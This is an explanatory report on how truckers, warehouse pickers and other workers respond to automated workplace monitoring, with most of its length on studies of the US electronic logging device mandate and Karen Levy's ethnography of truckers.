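# How workers adapt to automated monitoring in trucks, warehouses and construction sites

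## What automated oversight at work is and how people can respond to it

Automated oversight is the use of devices and software to record and judge workers' behaviour, with or without human review. Examples include a camera in a truck's cab, a warehouse picker's handheld scanner, an app that offers a courier the next delivery, and a location tag on a construction worker's helmet. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2024 that employers use such tools to track productivity, individual performance, safety and health, and workplace security. One device often serves several of these purposes. For example, a GPS tracker that a delivery firm buys to find stolen vans also shows how long each driver stopped for lunch.

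Researchers have studied the practice since the 1980s as electronic performance monitoring, the collection of data on work behaviour by technical means. Kalischko and Riedl (2021), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, trace the name to a 1987 report of the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment and note that early definitions mostly focused on call centres. A newer term, algorithmic management, covers software that uses monitoring data to assign, pace, rate or discipline work. For example, a time clock that stores hours is a form of monitoring, and using a program to draw up next week's shifts from those hours is algorithmic management.

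### How common it is

The most detailed recent figures come from the European Union. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, draws on a survey conducted in all 27 member states in 2024 and 2025. The survey reached over 70,000 workers, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. Digital systems record the working hours of 37 percent of EU workers, and cards track the entry, exit or movement of 36 percent. Cameras monitor the activities of 14 percent. Software assigns shifts to 24 percent and tasks to 21 percent, though the share for tasks reaches 40 percent in Poland.

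Tracking of workers' physical location by camera, sensor or GPS is heaviest in industries such as transport, mining, energy and construction. About 7 percent of EU workers, including many truckers and warehouse pickers, are both tracked this way and directed by software. Using the same survey, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that physically tracked workers had less autonomy, more intense work and more unsocial hours than other workers, whether or not software also managed them. These are associations at one point in time, and employers may simply put more cameras into jobs that were already tightly paced.

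Other estimates count firms instead of workers. *Employee Monitoring and Your New AI Supervisor* (Arnet, 2026) reports that almost 80 percent of US firms use some kind of employee monitoring. An OECD survey of over 6,000 firms in 2025, cited in *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (Minotakis, 2026), found that algorithmic management was spreading quickly, particularly in the United States and parts of Europe. These figures are not directly comparable with the European shares of workers, since a firm may monitor only one department.

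### From sensor to consequence

All these systems work in four steps. A sensor records something, a rule or statistical model classifies the recording, software adds the result to a score, and a consequence follows for the worker.

When a car cuts in ahead of a truck and the driver brakes hard, an accelerometer in the truck measures how fast it slows. According to NIOSH, the US government's research institute for occupational safety, an in-vehicle monitor records an event when the driver or vehicle exceeds a pre-set threshold, and some models also save video from before and after that moment. If the threshold were 0.45 g, for example, a little under half the acceleration of gravity, a truck that dropped from 60 to 40 miles per hour in 2 seconds would slow at about 0.46 g and trigger an event. If the same drop took 2.1 seconds, the truck would slow at about 0.43 g and the system would record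 nothing, although a tenth of a second is very weak evidence of which driver was in more danger.

The software then categorises the event. Motive, which sells cameras and tracking software to truck fleets, explains in *Harsh Driving* that each event is rated critical, high, medium or low in severity, and that a manager can open it to see the video, map location and speed graph. The company's Safety Score then measures events per 1,000 miles. Ignoring any weighting of different behaviours, a driver with two events in 2,500 miles has a rate of 0.8. Managers have four weeks to dismiss an event as inaccurate or unavoidable. If the manager accepts that another car caused one of the events, a hard brake, and dismisses it, the rate falls to 0.4, but it stays at 0.8 if the manager is too busy to review the event.

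The consequence may be coaching, in which a supervisor talks with the worker about the recorded behaviour, or something harsher. GAO's *Digital Surveillance*, published in September 2025, draws on 122 studies and interviews with 11 organisations. It lists reprimands, poor evaluations, lower pay, reduced hours and dismissal among the possible results when employers misread or misuse the data. Eight of the 11 organisations warned of decisions made without any human review. One researcher gave the example of a hotel housekeeper who cannot finish a room because there are no towels. A supervisor on the floor would hear the reason, but a system that registers only the unfinished room may trigger a reprimand.

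Power in a system like this depends on who sees the data, who sets the threshold and who can contest a result. In Motive's system, managers see every event, but drivers see their own scores only if a manager shares them. Only managers can dismiss an event, so a driver who wants the cut-in removed from the record has to persuade one. The Joint Research Centre's *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work* describes the general problem as an information asymmetry that weakens workers' bargaining power.

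Autonomy is a worker's freedom to decide how, how fast and in what order to do the job. For a trucker, this includes deciding to pull over when tired. Trust is each side's willingness to rely on the other without checking. The employer relies on the driver to take care on an empty road, and the driver relies on the employer to use recordings fairly. Workers and union representatives told GAO for its 2024 report that surveillance can make people feel distrusted. How employers monitor also matters, since six of the studies in the 2025 review linked a lack of openness about monitoring to worse mental health. Autonomy and trust can change independently, so a driver may resent the lost autonomy and still come to trust a company whose video has cleared them of blame for a crash.

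### Six responses

Employers hope that workers will respond to monitoring by actually improving. A driver, for example, may leave a longer gap to the vehicle ahead, so that a car cutting in no longer forces a hard brake. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* mentions an Australian mining company that reduced fatigue-related accidents to almost zero with headbands that track brainwaves. This result comes from a single company, and the article describes no comparison group.

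Reactivity is any change people make in their behaviour because they know they are being measured, and it can fade. A driver may be very careful in the first month with a new camera and return to old habits by the fourth. Cornelius König, a psychologist who reviewed the research on employee monitoring in 2025, told a magazine that workers "become habituated", and pointed to growing evidence that even police body cameras do little to change behaviour over the long term.

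Gaming means meeting a measure without doing what it is meant to measure. Office workers keep a keyboard active through a lunch break, and drivers learn which movements trigger the camera and avoid only those. Displacement means that workers commit fewer of the violations the system records but more of another kind that it doesn't. This is harder to spot because the monitored behaviour really does improve. Displacement is suspected with truckers' electronic hours logs because a 2020 study cited by the magazine found that monitored drivers broke the daily driving limit less often but crashed more.

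Some workers resist monitoring, secretly or openly, alone or in groups. Arnet recounts that when Meta began extensively recording its employees' computer activity in April 2026 to help train AI agents, staff pushed back until the company added limits such as 30-minute breaks from surveillance. Their resistance changed the system for everyone, which gaming it privately does not do.

Others quit. The German site Mitbestimmung describes a worker named Thonvold, who cared for dying patients and left because the productivity metrics kept her from doing the work as she understood it. Departures also distort the figures, because if the drivers who brake hardest leave, the fleet's average improves even though the remaining drivers brake as they did before.

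When a fleet's hard brakes fall by a third, the drivers may have become safer, they may be driving carefully only while the monitoring is new, or they may have learned what sets off the device. A mix of these responses could help explain why a 2022 meta-analysis by the management researcher Daniel Ravid, which pooled studies of more than 23,000 people, found no correlation between the level of monitoring and performance. The average would be near zero if monitoring did nothing, but also if some people improved while others got worse or learned to game the system.

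### The Hawthorne studies and the control group

The idea that people work differently because someone is studying them became famous through experiments at the Hawthorne Works, Western Electric's telephone-equipment factory outside Chicago. From 1924 to 1927, engineers varied the lighting for women who assembled relays and wound coils, and measured their output. Later accounts held that output rose with every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lamps. Improvement caused by attention alone became known as the Hawthorne effect.

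Nobody had formally analysed the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments, and most scholars believed that the data no longer existed. Levitt and List (2009) found them in two archives, in Milwaukee and Boston, and their paper, *Was there Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, called the famous pattern fictional. The engineers had made all their lighting changes on Mondays. Output jumped on those days, but it jumped just as much on Mondays without a change, because Saturday was always a poor day. In the second year the engineers changed the light in only one of three rooms. Output there peaked about 20 percent above its starting level, but it also rose substantially in the other two rooms. In summer it fell in all three.

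There may still have been a weaker effect. Output was 3 to 4 percent higher during experiments, but the difference disappeared once Levitt and List controlled for each room's monthly variation in output. Researchers therefore need to test for reactivity in each case, and its size depends on the workplace.

The two untouched rooms did by accident what a control group does on purpose. Researchers record the same outcome in both groups, before and after the new system starts, and subtract one change from the other:

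effect = (after − before, with the system) − (after − before, without it)

If hard brakes fall from 40 a week to 25 in the trucks with the system, and from 40 to 34 in the others, the system accounts for 9 of the 15 fewer hard brakes. Weather, traffic or a new delivery route may explain the other 6. This estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the system, which is more plausible when the groups are large and randomly assigned.

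CDC, the US public health agency to which NIOSH belongs, fitted 152 event recorders in trucks at seven business sites in five states. Drivers at five sites got instant feedback from dashboard lights and coaching from supervisors. Drivers at the two control sites had recorders but got no feedback. Comparing the groups therefore shows the effect of feedback but not of the recorder itself, since every truck had one. With only two control sites, a change of manager at one could also affect the result.

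### Why alerts and injuries need separate counts

People can lower the number of alerts at several points in the chain from sensor to score without improving safety outcomes, meaning crashes, injuries and deaths. The company can raise the threshold, a manager can dismiss more events, or drivers can learn what triggers an alert. Judging a system by its own alerts will therefore tend to make it look successful.

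Researchers measure alerts instead of crashes because crashes are rare. In a fleet with ten crashes a year, chance alone can easily make the next year's total seven or thirteen, so the effect of a system that prevented two would not be detectable. A fall in hard brakes from 10,000 to 8,000 is far too large to be chance variation of that kind, but it matters for safety only if hard brakes and crashes rise and fall together, and gaming and displacement weaken that relationship.

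Much of the literature does not cover injuries. The six main outcomes in Kalischko and Riedl's review are stress, job satisfaction, motivation, trust, commitment and performance. Of the 122 studies GAO reviewed in 2025, 36 looked at physical health and safety. Thirteen found that monitoring can lower the risk of injury, and four found that it raised the risk. The purpose of the monitoring seems to matter a good deal, because the organisations that expected harm were mostly talking about systems that track output, which can push people to hurry.

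### What an ethnographer can see

Numbers of either kind leave out what workers think they are doing. Ethnography, in which a researcher spends months among the people under study, can show this. In the classic case for monitored work, the sociologist Michael Burawoy ran machines for ten months in 1974 and 1975 in the engine division of a multinational company in South Chicago. *Mythologies of Work* (Burawoy and Lukacs, 1985) describes a shop where the company paid most operators individual piece rates, with extra pay for output above 100 percent of the standard for a job.

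The operators had turned this into a game, which they called "making out". Minotakis, drawing on Burawoy's 1979 book on the factory, relates that some were content with 125 percent, while others were in a foul mood unless they reached 140, the ceiling that everyone recognised. Foremen helped operators to make out, and workers disciplined colleagues who exceeded the ceiling. Burawoy argued that the game, more than the money, gave workers and management a common interest in keeping production going, and that players who were busy winning did not question the rules.

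Production records alone would hardly have revealed that the workers enforced an output limit on one another. Output would have bunched at or below 140 percent, and an analyst might have mistaken this for the limit of the machines. The operators also saw their own effort differently from how an outsider saw it. In the Social Science Bites interview *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace* (2016), Burawoy recalled asking them why they worked so hard when they were guaranteed a minimum wage however little they did. They were furious, because they did not believe they were working hard.

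Burawoy's ten months in one machine shop cannot establish how many other shops had such a game. He studied that factory because it was the only one where he could get a job, with help from a relative who managed the engineering department. Minotakis sees something like this game among today's app couriers, who look for the best spot near a popular restaurant or try to work out how many offers they can decline before the app gives them worse ones. Unlike the Chicago machinists, who knew what counted as 140 percent, the couriers have to guess at the rules, each of them alone and in competition with the others.

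## Electronic logs in US trucks: working hours, speeding and crashes

Most long-haul truck drivers in the United States are paid by the mile, much as the machinists in Burawoy's factory were paid by the piece. Federal law limits how many hours a day they may drive. Since December 2017 it has also required most of them to use an electronic logging device (ELD), which is wired to the truck's engine and records driving time. Governments rarely impose automated monitoring on a whole industry on a known date, so researchers could use the rule to compare working hours, driving and crashes before and after it took effect.

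### Eleven hours of driving in a fourteen-hour day

Congress first ordered limits on truckers' hours in 1935. Under the present rules, as described in *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (Congressional Research Service, 2020), a driver who has had 10 hours off may drive for up to 11 hours, but only within the 14 hours after coming on duty. Meals, refueling and waiting do not pause the 14-hour clock. Drivers are also limited to 60 hours on duty in seven days or 70 in eight, and can reset this count by taking 34 hours off. Regulators revised the rules on short breaks and on splitting sleep in September 2020, but left the 11-hour and 14-hour limits in place.

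In *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*, FreightWaves reporter Rachel Premack follows Lisa and Lee Schmitt, a couple hauling ready-cracked eggs. They came on duty in Minnesota at 9 a.m., but a trailer repair and slow loading kept them there until 2 p.m. Their 14-hour limit ended at 11 p.m., so they had nine hours left for driving instead of 11. They reached Cedar Rapids, Iowa, at 8:30 p.m. If traffic had left them half an hour short of the city at 11 p.m., the compulsory 10-hour rest would have made them late for their 9 a.m. appointment. They are paid only for the miles they drive, so they earned nothing for the five hours of waiting.

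Because roads have speed limits, the simplest way for drivers paid by the mile to earn more, or to make up for a delay, is to drive for longer. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that slow loading and unloading costs drivers $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion a year, or about $1,300 to $1,500 each. Some drivers also said they had to break the rules to meet their dispatchers' schedules.

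Until the mandate, most drivers recorded their hours by hand in a paper logbook, which some people in the trade called a "comic book". A driver who stopped at 11:40 p.m. could write 11 p.m., and a roadside inspector had little to check the entry against. In surveys, between 40 and 75 percent of drivers admitted to breaking the working-hours rules, depending on how the survey defined a violation. Between 2004 and 2007, inspectors found violations serious enough to order a driver off the road in only about 5 percent of the drivers they checked. The figures are not directly comparable, since an inspection covers about a week and a survey answer may cover years, but inspectors were probably missing many violations.

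### The mandate and its forecast

An ELD takes its data from the engine, so it records driving without any entry by the driver. It cannot detect whether the driver of a parked truck is loading or resting. Trucking companies (carriers) must therefore keep documents such as bills of lading to check the rest of the log.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucking, tried to require electronic recorders in 2010. A federal appeals court threw out that rule because the agency had not dealt with the risk that companies would use the devices to harass drivers. Congress ordered a new mandate in 2012, and the final rule, FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), required compliance by 18 December 2017. Strict enforcement, with heavier penalties, began on 1 April 2018. Fleets that already had an older type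 of recorder could keep it for two more years. The rule exempted trucks older than model year 2000 and drivers who need a log on no more than eight days in any 30.

FMCSA forecast that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. The forecast assumes that recorders make drivers keep to the working-hours limits, that keeping to the limits makes them less tired, and that less tired drivers crash less. There is little firm evidence about how many crashes tiredness causes, because no test measures tiredness the way a blood test measures alcohol. The Congressional Research Service repeats an estimate that up to 20 percent of truck and bus crashes involve a tired driver, but also cites a National Academies panel that found too little information for any reliable figure. If the true share is a few percent, the mandate could prevent far fewer crashes than if it is 20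 percent.

Safety was also a minor part of the financial case for the rule. FMCSA estimated yearly benefits of about $3.0 billion, of which $2.5 billion came from reduced paperwork and $579 million from fewer crashes. The yearly cost was $1.9 billion, so the savings from fewer crashes would not have covered it on their own.

National death counts could not have confirmed the forecast, because a drop of 26 deaths is too small to detect in them. Crashes involving large trucks killed 4,761 people in 2017, and chance alone typically moves a total of that size by about 70 from one year to the next. Testing the forecast requires comparing carriers that the mandate affected with carriers that it did not.

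### Fewer hours violations, more unsafe driving

Many of the largest carriers had installed recorders years before the mandate. *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) used eight of them as a control group for smaller carriers. The data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between 1 January 2017 and 1 September 2018. A crash is recordable if it kills someone, sends someone for immediate medical treatment away from the scene, or leaves a vehicle that needs towing.

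The mandate reduced hours-of-service violations. Carriers with a single truck had 43 percent fewer afterwards, according to the University of Arkansas, where Balthrop works. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers' article in the trade magazine MH&L News, gives the underlying figures. Before the mandate, inspectors found an intentional violation, such as a false log or driving past the daily limit, in 10.6 percent of inspections of independent owner-operators, drivers who run their own trucks. That fell to 8.0 percent during the first months of light enforcement and to 6.0 percent under strict enforcement. It then levelled off, probably because inspections are so rare that some drivers still found the risk worth taking.

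At the same time, single-truck carriers had 26 percent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, following too closely and changing lanes frequently. The researchers also published simple counts comparing roughly the first eight months of 2017 with the same months of 2018, without adjusting for the control group.

| Carrier | Unsafe-driving violations per week | Crashes per week |
|---|---|---|
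| Independent owner-operators | up 43.4% (from 248 to 356) | up 11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | up 18.6% | up by a similar amount |
| Large carriers with their own fleets | up 6.5% | slightly down, within chance variation |

Violations rose most among owner-operators, whose compliance with the hours rules also improved most, and least among large fleets, for which the mandate changed almost nothing. A general change in policing or weather would not obviously produce that pattern.

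The result for crashes is less certain. Scott and colleagues concluded that small firms' crashes did not fall relative to those of large firms and may have risen. According to Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn't reduced crashes, study reveals*, an earlier version of the paper, which they circulated in January 2019, estimated 2,290 to 3,266 additional crashes a year, whereas FMCSA had forecast 1,844 fewer. The published claim that crashes did not fall is much easier to defend than the claim that they rose.

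### Why a legal day can be a faster one

Scott and colleagues explain the rise in unsafe driving as displacement, an idea from criminology. For example, a burglar may move to the next street when police start to patrol the first. Displacement can happen when a stricter check leaves the motive for an offence unchanged and another offence serves the same purpose. The ELD mandate fits this description because drivers still earned by the mile and the new records covered their hours, not how they drove.

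A 640-mile run at an average of 55 miles per hour takes 11.6 hours, about 38 minutes more than the 11 hours the law allows. With a paper log, a driver could finish the run and write down 11 hours. With an ELD, the driver has to average about 58 miles per hour to arrive within the limit. A driver who averaged 55 and stopped on time would be 35 miles short. At $2.34 a mile, the average rate that FreightWaves quoted, that would delay about $82 of income, and the load would arrive at least 10 hours late.

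Waiting makes the pressure to speed much stronger. A driver can wait three hours within the 14-hour window without losing any driving time. After four hours at a loading dock, only 10 hours are left for driving, and the driver must average 64 miles per hour to cover the 640 miles. After a five-hour wait, like the Schmitts' in Minnesota, the average rises to 71. These averages include towns, ramps and traffic, so the speed on the open highway would have to be higher.

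If driving past the eleventh hour is twice as risky as the average hour before it, the illegal 38 minutes carry as much risk as 76 ordinary minutes, or about 12 percent of the risk of an 11-hour drive. The faster, legal run would then be more dangerous if the extra 3 miles per hour raised the risk in each of the 11 hours by more than 12 percent. The factor of two is only an assumption, and the calculation leaves out the benefit of stopping earlier and sleeping longer. But it shows how a small increase in speed over a whole day can cancel the gain from cutting a short, tired stretch at the end.

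A few industry accounts support the idea that drivers speed up under time pressure. DiGiacomo (2017), a driver who testified to a House of Representatives committee, worked in the early 1990s for a company that used electronic recorders and dismissed drivers for repeated violations. Stuck behind a slow dump truck on a mountain road with the hours running out, DiGiacomo began edging over the centre line to look for a chance to pass. The head of KeepTruckin, the device maker now called Motive, told the trade magazine CCJ that its drivers tended to go faster after waiting more than two hours at a customer's site. But CCJ's *Survey* found that only 4 percent of fleets would "definitely" raise their trucks' speeds to recover lost time. This need not contradict the displacement theory, because the question was about company policy, and owner-operators decide for themselves how fast to drive.

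### The fleets that volunteered

The most detailed evidence in favour of recorders came from carriers that had installed them before they had to. For FMCSA's *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014), a Virginia Tech team under Jeffrey Hickman collected records from 11 carriers for 2008 to 2012, covering 15.6 billion miles and 82,943 crashes. The team adjusted for the year, the carrier, the type of route and other safety equipment. Trucks with recorders had 11.7 percent fewer crashes per mile and 53 percent fewer violations of the driving limits than trucks without them.

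Trucks with recorders had almost no advantage in serious crashes. Their rate of recordable crashes was 0.99 times the rate in the other trucks, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.06. Hickman's team attributed this to a lack of data, but the interval includes a reduction of at most 8 percent, so the data were good enough to make a reduction of 11.7 percent in these crashes unlikely. The ratio was also 0.99 for crashes that the team linked to fatigue, which the hours limits are meant to prevent. There were few of these crashes, and the interval of 0.80 to 1.22 is wide enough to include a useful benefit or a real harm.

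Scott and colleagues counted only recordable crashes, and neither they nor Hickman's team found a clear fall in those, so the two studies do not conflict on the one crash measure they share. The 11.7 percent figure comes from a total that includes many lesser collisions, which some carriers write down and others ignore.

The results also differed widely between carriers. Six of the 11 had trucks that used recorders for their logs. Before any adjustment, the trucks with recorders crashed more often per mile than the others in three of those six, and in one carrier the rate was 6.72 crashes per million miles against 3.73. One company drove more than half of all the miles with recorders, and its trucks with recorders had a much lower crash rate than the rest of its fleet. The average may therefore depend heavily on other factors at that company.

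The OOIDA Foundation's *Review of FMCSAs Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits* (2018) criticized how Hickman's team had found its carriers. The foundation is the research arm of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which had campaigned against the mandate. It objected that the researchers had contacted selected carriers by email and telephone and sought out those that ran trucks both with and without recorders, so the sample could not represent the industry. Hickman's team acknowledged that its data leaned towards large for-hire carriers. It had also excluded a twelfth carrier that had installed recorders mainly in new drivers' trucks, because this would have made the recorders look worse than they were.

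A company that buys recorders voluntarily expects to benefit from them. It probably has dispatchers who can use the data to plan routes, and it may be improving its safety in other ways. One carrier's crash rate in the Virginia Tech data fell 45 percent after it installed recorders, but it had also begun to put more effort into software for predicting risk. A driver with one truck who buys the cheapest device because the law requires it has none of this support. Even if the 11.7 percent were entirely due to the recorders, it would be a poor guide to the mandate's effect on that driver.

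### Weak points in the 2021 study

The control group in the study by Scott and colleagues is eight large carriers. They are a useful comparison because they already had recorders, but they differ from owner-operators in almost every other way. For example, large carriers can leave spare trailers at customers' sites to be loaded in advance, so their drivers wait less. The two groups' records might therefore have diverged even without the mandate. If demand for freight was rising in 2018, small carriers may have taken on a larger share of the extra work, driven more miles, and had more crashes and violations for that reason alone.

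The researchers tried to rule this out using an index of national freight spending, federal records of newly registered carriers and the number of inspections at each size of carrier. Their conclusion about crashes did not change. But a national index cannot show which carriers drove the extra miles. The Virginia Tech team knew each truck's yearly mileage, the only respect in which its study is clearly stronger.

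Violations and crashes could also have risen if beginners replaced experienced owner-operators. Many drivers threatened to quit over the mandate, but FreightWaves found no study showing that large numbers did.

The data also end only five months after strict enforcement began, when owner-operators were still learning to plan a day around a clock they could not adjust. Land Line reports weekly crash totals of 1,717 before the mandate, 1,912 under light enforcement and 1,703 under strict enforcement. The higher total under light enforcement covers mid-December to the end of March, when snow and ice cause crashes regardless of the mandate. The counts in the table avoid this seasonal problem because they compare the same months in both years.

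The OOIDA Foundation welcomed the study's conclusions but raised two objections. States can take months to send in their records, so the latest figures may have been incomplete, and the federal database does not show which carriers were exempt from the mandate. Neither objection accounts for the increase in violations, since missing records from 2018 would make it look smaller than it was and exempt drivers in the sample would dilute any effect. But dilution weakens the finding on crashes, because it could also hide a modest fall among drivers who had switched to ELDs.

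### Did speeding go up or down?

Steve Bryan, head of the trucking data firm Vigillo, told CCJ that speeding violations fell dramatically across the industry in the eight months after 1 April 2018, compared with the eight months before. He explained that many ELDs come with software that lets the office see how fast a truck is going, and drivers slow down when their employer can see their speed. This is the opposite of displacement, because the device lets employers monitor speed as well as the working hours that the law requires it to record.

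The mix of carriers may explain part of the disagreement. Industry-wide totals include many drivers whose bosses can check their speed, while owner-operators receive their own speed data. But the mix cannot explain all of it, because in the researchers' counts unsafe-driving violations rose slightly even among the large fleets.

The choice of months probably matters more. Bryan's "before" period ran from August 2017 to March 2018, so the mandate was already in force for more than three of its eight months, and any early rise in speeding would count as part of the baseline. Bryan also compared autumn and winter with spring, summer and autumn. Scott and colleagues compared matching months and separated carriers by size, so their result deserves more weight. Bryan did not dispute their findings on crashes.

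### Crashes and deaths since 2018

Later evidence has not supported the forecast. Researchers who made a similar comparison of road deaths found no reduction after the mandate and possibly an increase. About five years after the mandate began, the Transportation Department sent Congress a report on it. John Gallagher describes the report in FreightWaves' *DOT*. Inspectors cited hours violations in 1.19 percent of driver inspections in December 2017 and about 0.77 percent in December 2021. The department could not separate the devices' effect on safety from the effects of other changes, including the new hours rules of September 2020, the exemptions for relief supplies during the pandemic, and a new national database of drivers' drug and alcohol violations.

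Speeding did not decline over the longer run either. In FMCSA data quoted by FreightWaves, the share of drivers with a speeding violation rose from 4.45 percent in 2018 to 5.07 percent in 2023. Without a control group, these figures are weak evidence that ELDs caused the rise, but they make it less likely that drivers drove faster only while the devices were new.

Deaths in crashes involving large trucks have risen and then fallen. Overdrive's *New truck crash stats show safety improved* gives 5,959 deaths in 2022, 5,478 in 2023 and 5,340 in 2024. The 2024 total is about 12 percent higher than the 4,761 deaths in 2017. It is also 58 percent higher than in 2009, the lowest year since records began in 1975, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026). Much of the increase since 2009 therefore came before the mandate, and deaths fell after 2022 with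 the mandate still in place.

A better test has become harder to run because few trucks remain for comparison. Nearly all carriers now have ELDs, and older recorders stopped meeting the legal requirement in December 2019. The main exception is trucks with engines from before 2000. The University of Arkansas suggests that researchers study whether some firms keep old trucks on the road to avoid the mandate. If they do, those trucks would make a poor control group, since their drivers would be the ones who most wanted to avoid a recorder and the trucks would lack two decades of improvements in reliability.

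## How truckers resisted electronic logs and what the logs did to their autonomy

Inspection records show that truckers broke the hours-of-service rules less often after the ELD mandate. Karen Levy's ethnography *Data Driven* (2022) gives the fullest account of how a driver now decides to stop for the night, what a dispatcher can demand, and who alters a log and why, none of which the records can show. Levy, a sociologist and lawyer at Cornell University, spent about a decade among truckers, their managers and the officers who inspect them.

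### Fieldwork at truck stops

Levy began her research in 2011, when she heard a radio report about a federal plan to monitor drivers' hours electronically. According to New America's *In it for the Long Haul* (2022), she went to a truck stop that afternoon to see what talking to truckers would be like. Over the following years she interviewed drivers at truck stops and in bars, read their magazines, went to trade shows and law offices, and met managers, regulators and labour organisers. FreightWaves' *Book by Cornell professor takes skeptical look at ELDs, surveillance* reports that she did hundreds of interviews.

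Levy wanted to know what happens when a machine enforces a rule that people had enforced loosely. Paper logs, for example, had let a driver take 20 extra minutes to reach a safe place to park. In the interview *Cyborg Trucking* (Phenomenal World, 2022), she says people often automate a rule before they discover the good reasons for applying it imperfectly. Employers benefited from loose enforcement too, since a driver who could hide an hour could make up for a slow loading dock.

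Truckers had lost union membership and pay before electronic logs arrived. About 60 percent of the industry belonged to unions in the early 1970s and 25 percent in the 1990s, Levy told Phenomenal World. A driver's yearly pay fell from $110,000 in 1980, evidently in today's money, to $47,000. She blames deregulation, which ended federal freight rates and let new companies compete on price. Drivers still had their independence, and they often told her they had chosen the job because they didn't want anyone looking over their shoulder. Many live in the cab for weeks, so a device there is also in their home.

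Many drivers said that monitors in the cab made them feel like criminals or children. In a passage quoted in WSJ's *‘Data Driven’ Review*, Levy writes that the mandate treated drivers as "untrustworthy liars who needed to be better policed". Veterans with millions of safe miles objected more than younger drivers, who had never worked any other way.

Truck-stop interviews are not a random sample, and drivers with a grievance may be more willing to talk. Levy acknowledged in Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers* that the industry has thousands of companies and that she did not mean to indict them all. Her evidence is strong on how the devices changed relations at work, but weak on how many drivers felt the change.

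### "You have hours"

Truckers don't have to use all 11 hours of driving time the rules allow, and federal law forbids them to drive when they are too tired to do it safely. But Levy found that drivers' own sense of their tiredness counted for less once the office could see how much legal time they had left.

The law professor Ari Waldman retells one exchange from the book in a review for the online journal Jotwell. Starting at 12:57 one afternoon, a company messaged a driver for 90 minutes, at times a minute apart, asking about the delivery and why the driver had not called back. The driver was asleep. "Why aren't you rolling?" the company wrote. "You have hours". When the driver answered that a bad storm made it impossible to move, the company replied three minutes later that the Weather Channel showed a "small rain shower". With a paper log, the driver could have ended the argument by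 claiming to be out of legal driving hours.

Dispatchers once depended on drivers to tell them where a truck was, what the road was like and when the load would arrive. Levy (2015) argues in *The Contexts of Control* that fleet systems move this knowledge to the office by collecting it in real time. Dispatchers can then dispute what drivers report, even though their screens don't show a crosswind on a bridge or how badly a driver slept.

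When it proposed the mandate, FMCSA (2014) reported that crashes involving a drowsy, sleeping or fatigued truck driver caused an average of 85 deaths a year between 2005 and 2009. A fatigued driver had also exceeded the driving limits in an average of only nine fatal crashes a year. Investigators must have missed some violations because paper logs hid them, but many of the tired drivers in these crashes were probably within their legal hours, and an accurate log would not have stopped them.

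In *Labor Under Many Eyes*, Levy cites an industry survey in which 78 percent of drivers said that after the mandate they felt more pressure to drive when they thought it better to stop. As she notes, the survey was not representative, and angry drivers may have been more likely to fill it in, but the result matches what she heard in person. Drivers feel this pressure because breaks do not stop the 14-hour clock and even a small overrun now goes on record as a violation.

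### From legal log to company monitor

The law requires little more than a record of driving time. Devices do not have to send the truck's location to the office in real time, but companies may buy ones that do. Levy compares the mandate to a rule that every worker must own a telephone that makes calls. Almost nobody sells a phone that does only that, so workers would end up with smartphones with GPS and a camera. In trucking, the log is often part of a fleet management system that also records speed, fuel use and departures from the recommended route. Some systems add a camera that checks the driver's eyelids for signs of tiredness.

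Extra monitoring became more attractive after the mandate because companies had to pay for a log anyway. FMCSA's 2014 prices for fleet management systems that could keep the required log ranged from $165 to $832 per truck per year, and the typical product the agency used for its estimates cost $495. Before the mandate, a company that wanted to monitor braking and speed had to justify the whole $495. Afterward, it had to spend at least $165 on a log, so the monitoring added at most $330.

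Employers have found uses for the data unrelated to tiredness. American Affairs' *Panopticons of the Interstate*, a trucker's review of Levy's book, quotes her account of a product from the technology firm Omnitracs that analyses hours-of-service data for small changes in habits that suggest a driver is about to quit. Insurers and companies that sell overnight parking also want the data.

Levy calls the arrangement "surveillance interoperability", meaning that monitoring by government, employers and outside firms fits together, and each kind makes the others cheaper or easier to justify. She adds that regulators knew this would happen. The 2014 proposal supports her claim, since it based its cost estimates on a full fleet management system, though it noted that manufacturers had begun to sell simpler units without live tracking. Large companies backed the mandate partly because they could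 afford it more easily than small rivals and benefit more from the data.

But companies were already monitoring truckers before the mandate. The American Affairs reviewer remembers typing messages on a satellite unit in a parent's truck in 1993, and the largest carriers had electronic recorders years before the law required them. The mandate probably mattered most at companies that would not have bought such a system otherwise. Levy suggests separating the legally required log from everything else, so that employers cannot access data collected for the state. Regulators discussed such a limit but did not adopt it.

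### Inspectors in the driver's cab

Roadside officers used to take a driver's paper logbook away and study it at leisure while the driver waited. An electronic logging device (ELD) is wired to the truck, so in the early years officers had to climb into the cab, where they often found a model they didn't know. Some only glanced at the screen. Others needed the driver's help to use it, and Levy saw officers and drivers briefly share their irritation with the device.

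This gave drivers some standing in an encounter where they had had very little, but no power over the outcome, because the officer could still order the truck off the road. The advantage also came from unfamiliarity, which wears off. FMCSA had planned only about $3.7 million a year for inspectors' scanners and training to deal with the problem, compared with $956 million for the devices themselves.

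### Jokes, decoys, exit and protest

Mockery was the mildest form of resistance. *Data Driven* opens with a story from a trucking periodical about superhero machines that cannot save humanity because the law requires them to rest. Jokes like this carried no risk for drivers and changed no rules, but they spread the objection that the device applies the rules regardless of what needs doing.

Some officers disliked inspecting electronic logs, so many truckers without an ELD put a sticker on the cab saying they had one, and some officers then did not ask for the log at all. Other drivers tampered with the equipment and shared methods at truck stops and on message boards. The American Affairs reviewer suspects that tampering mostly got people fired. Neither approach helped drivers who followed the rules.

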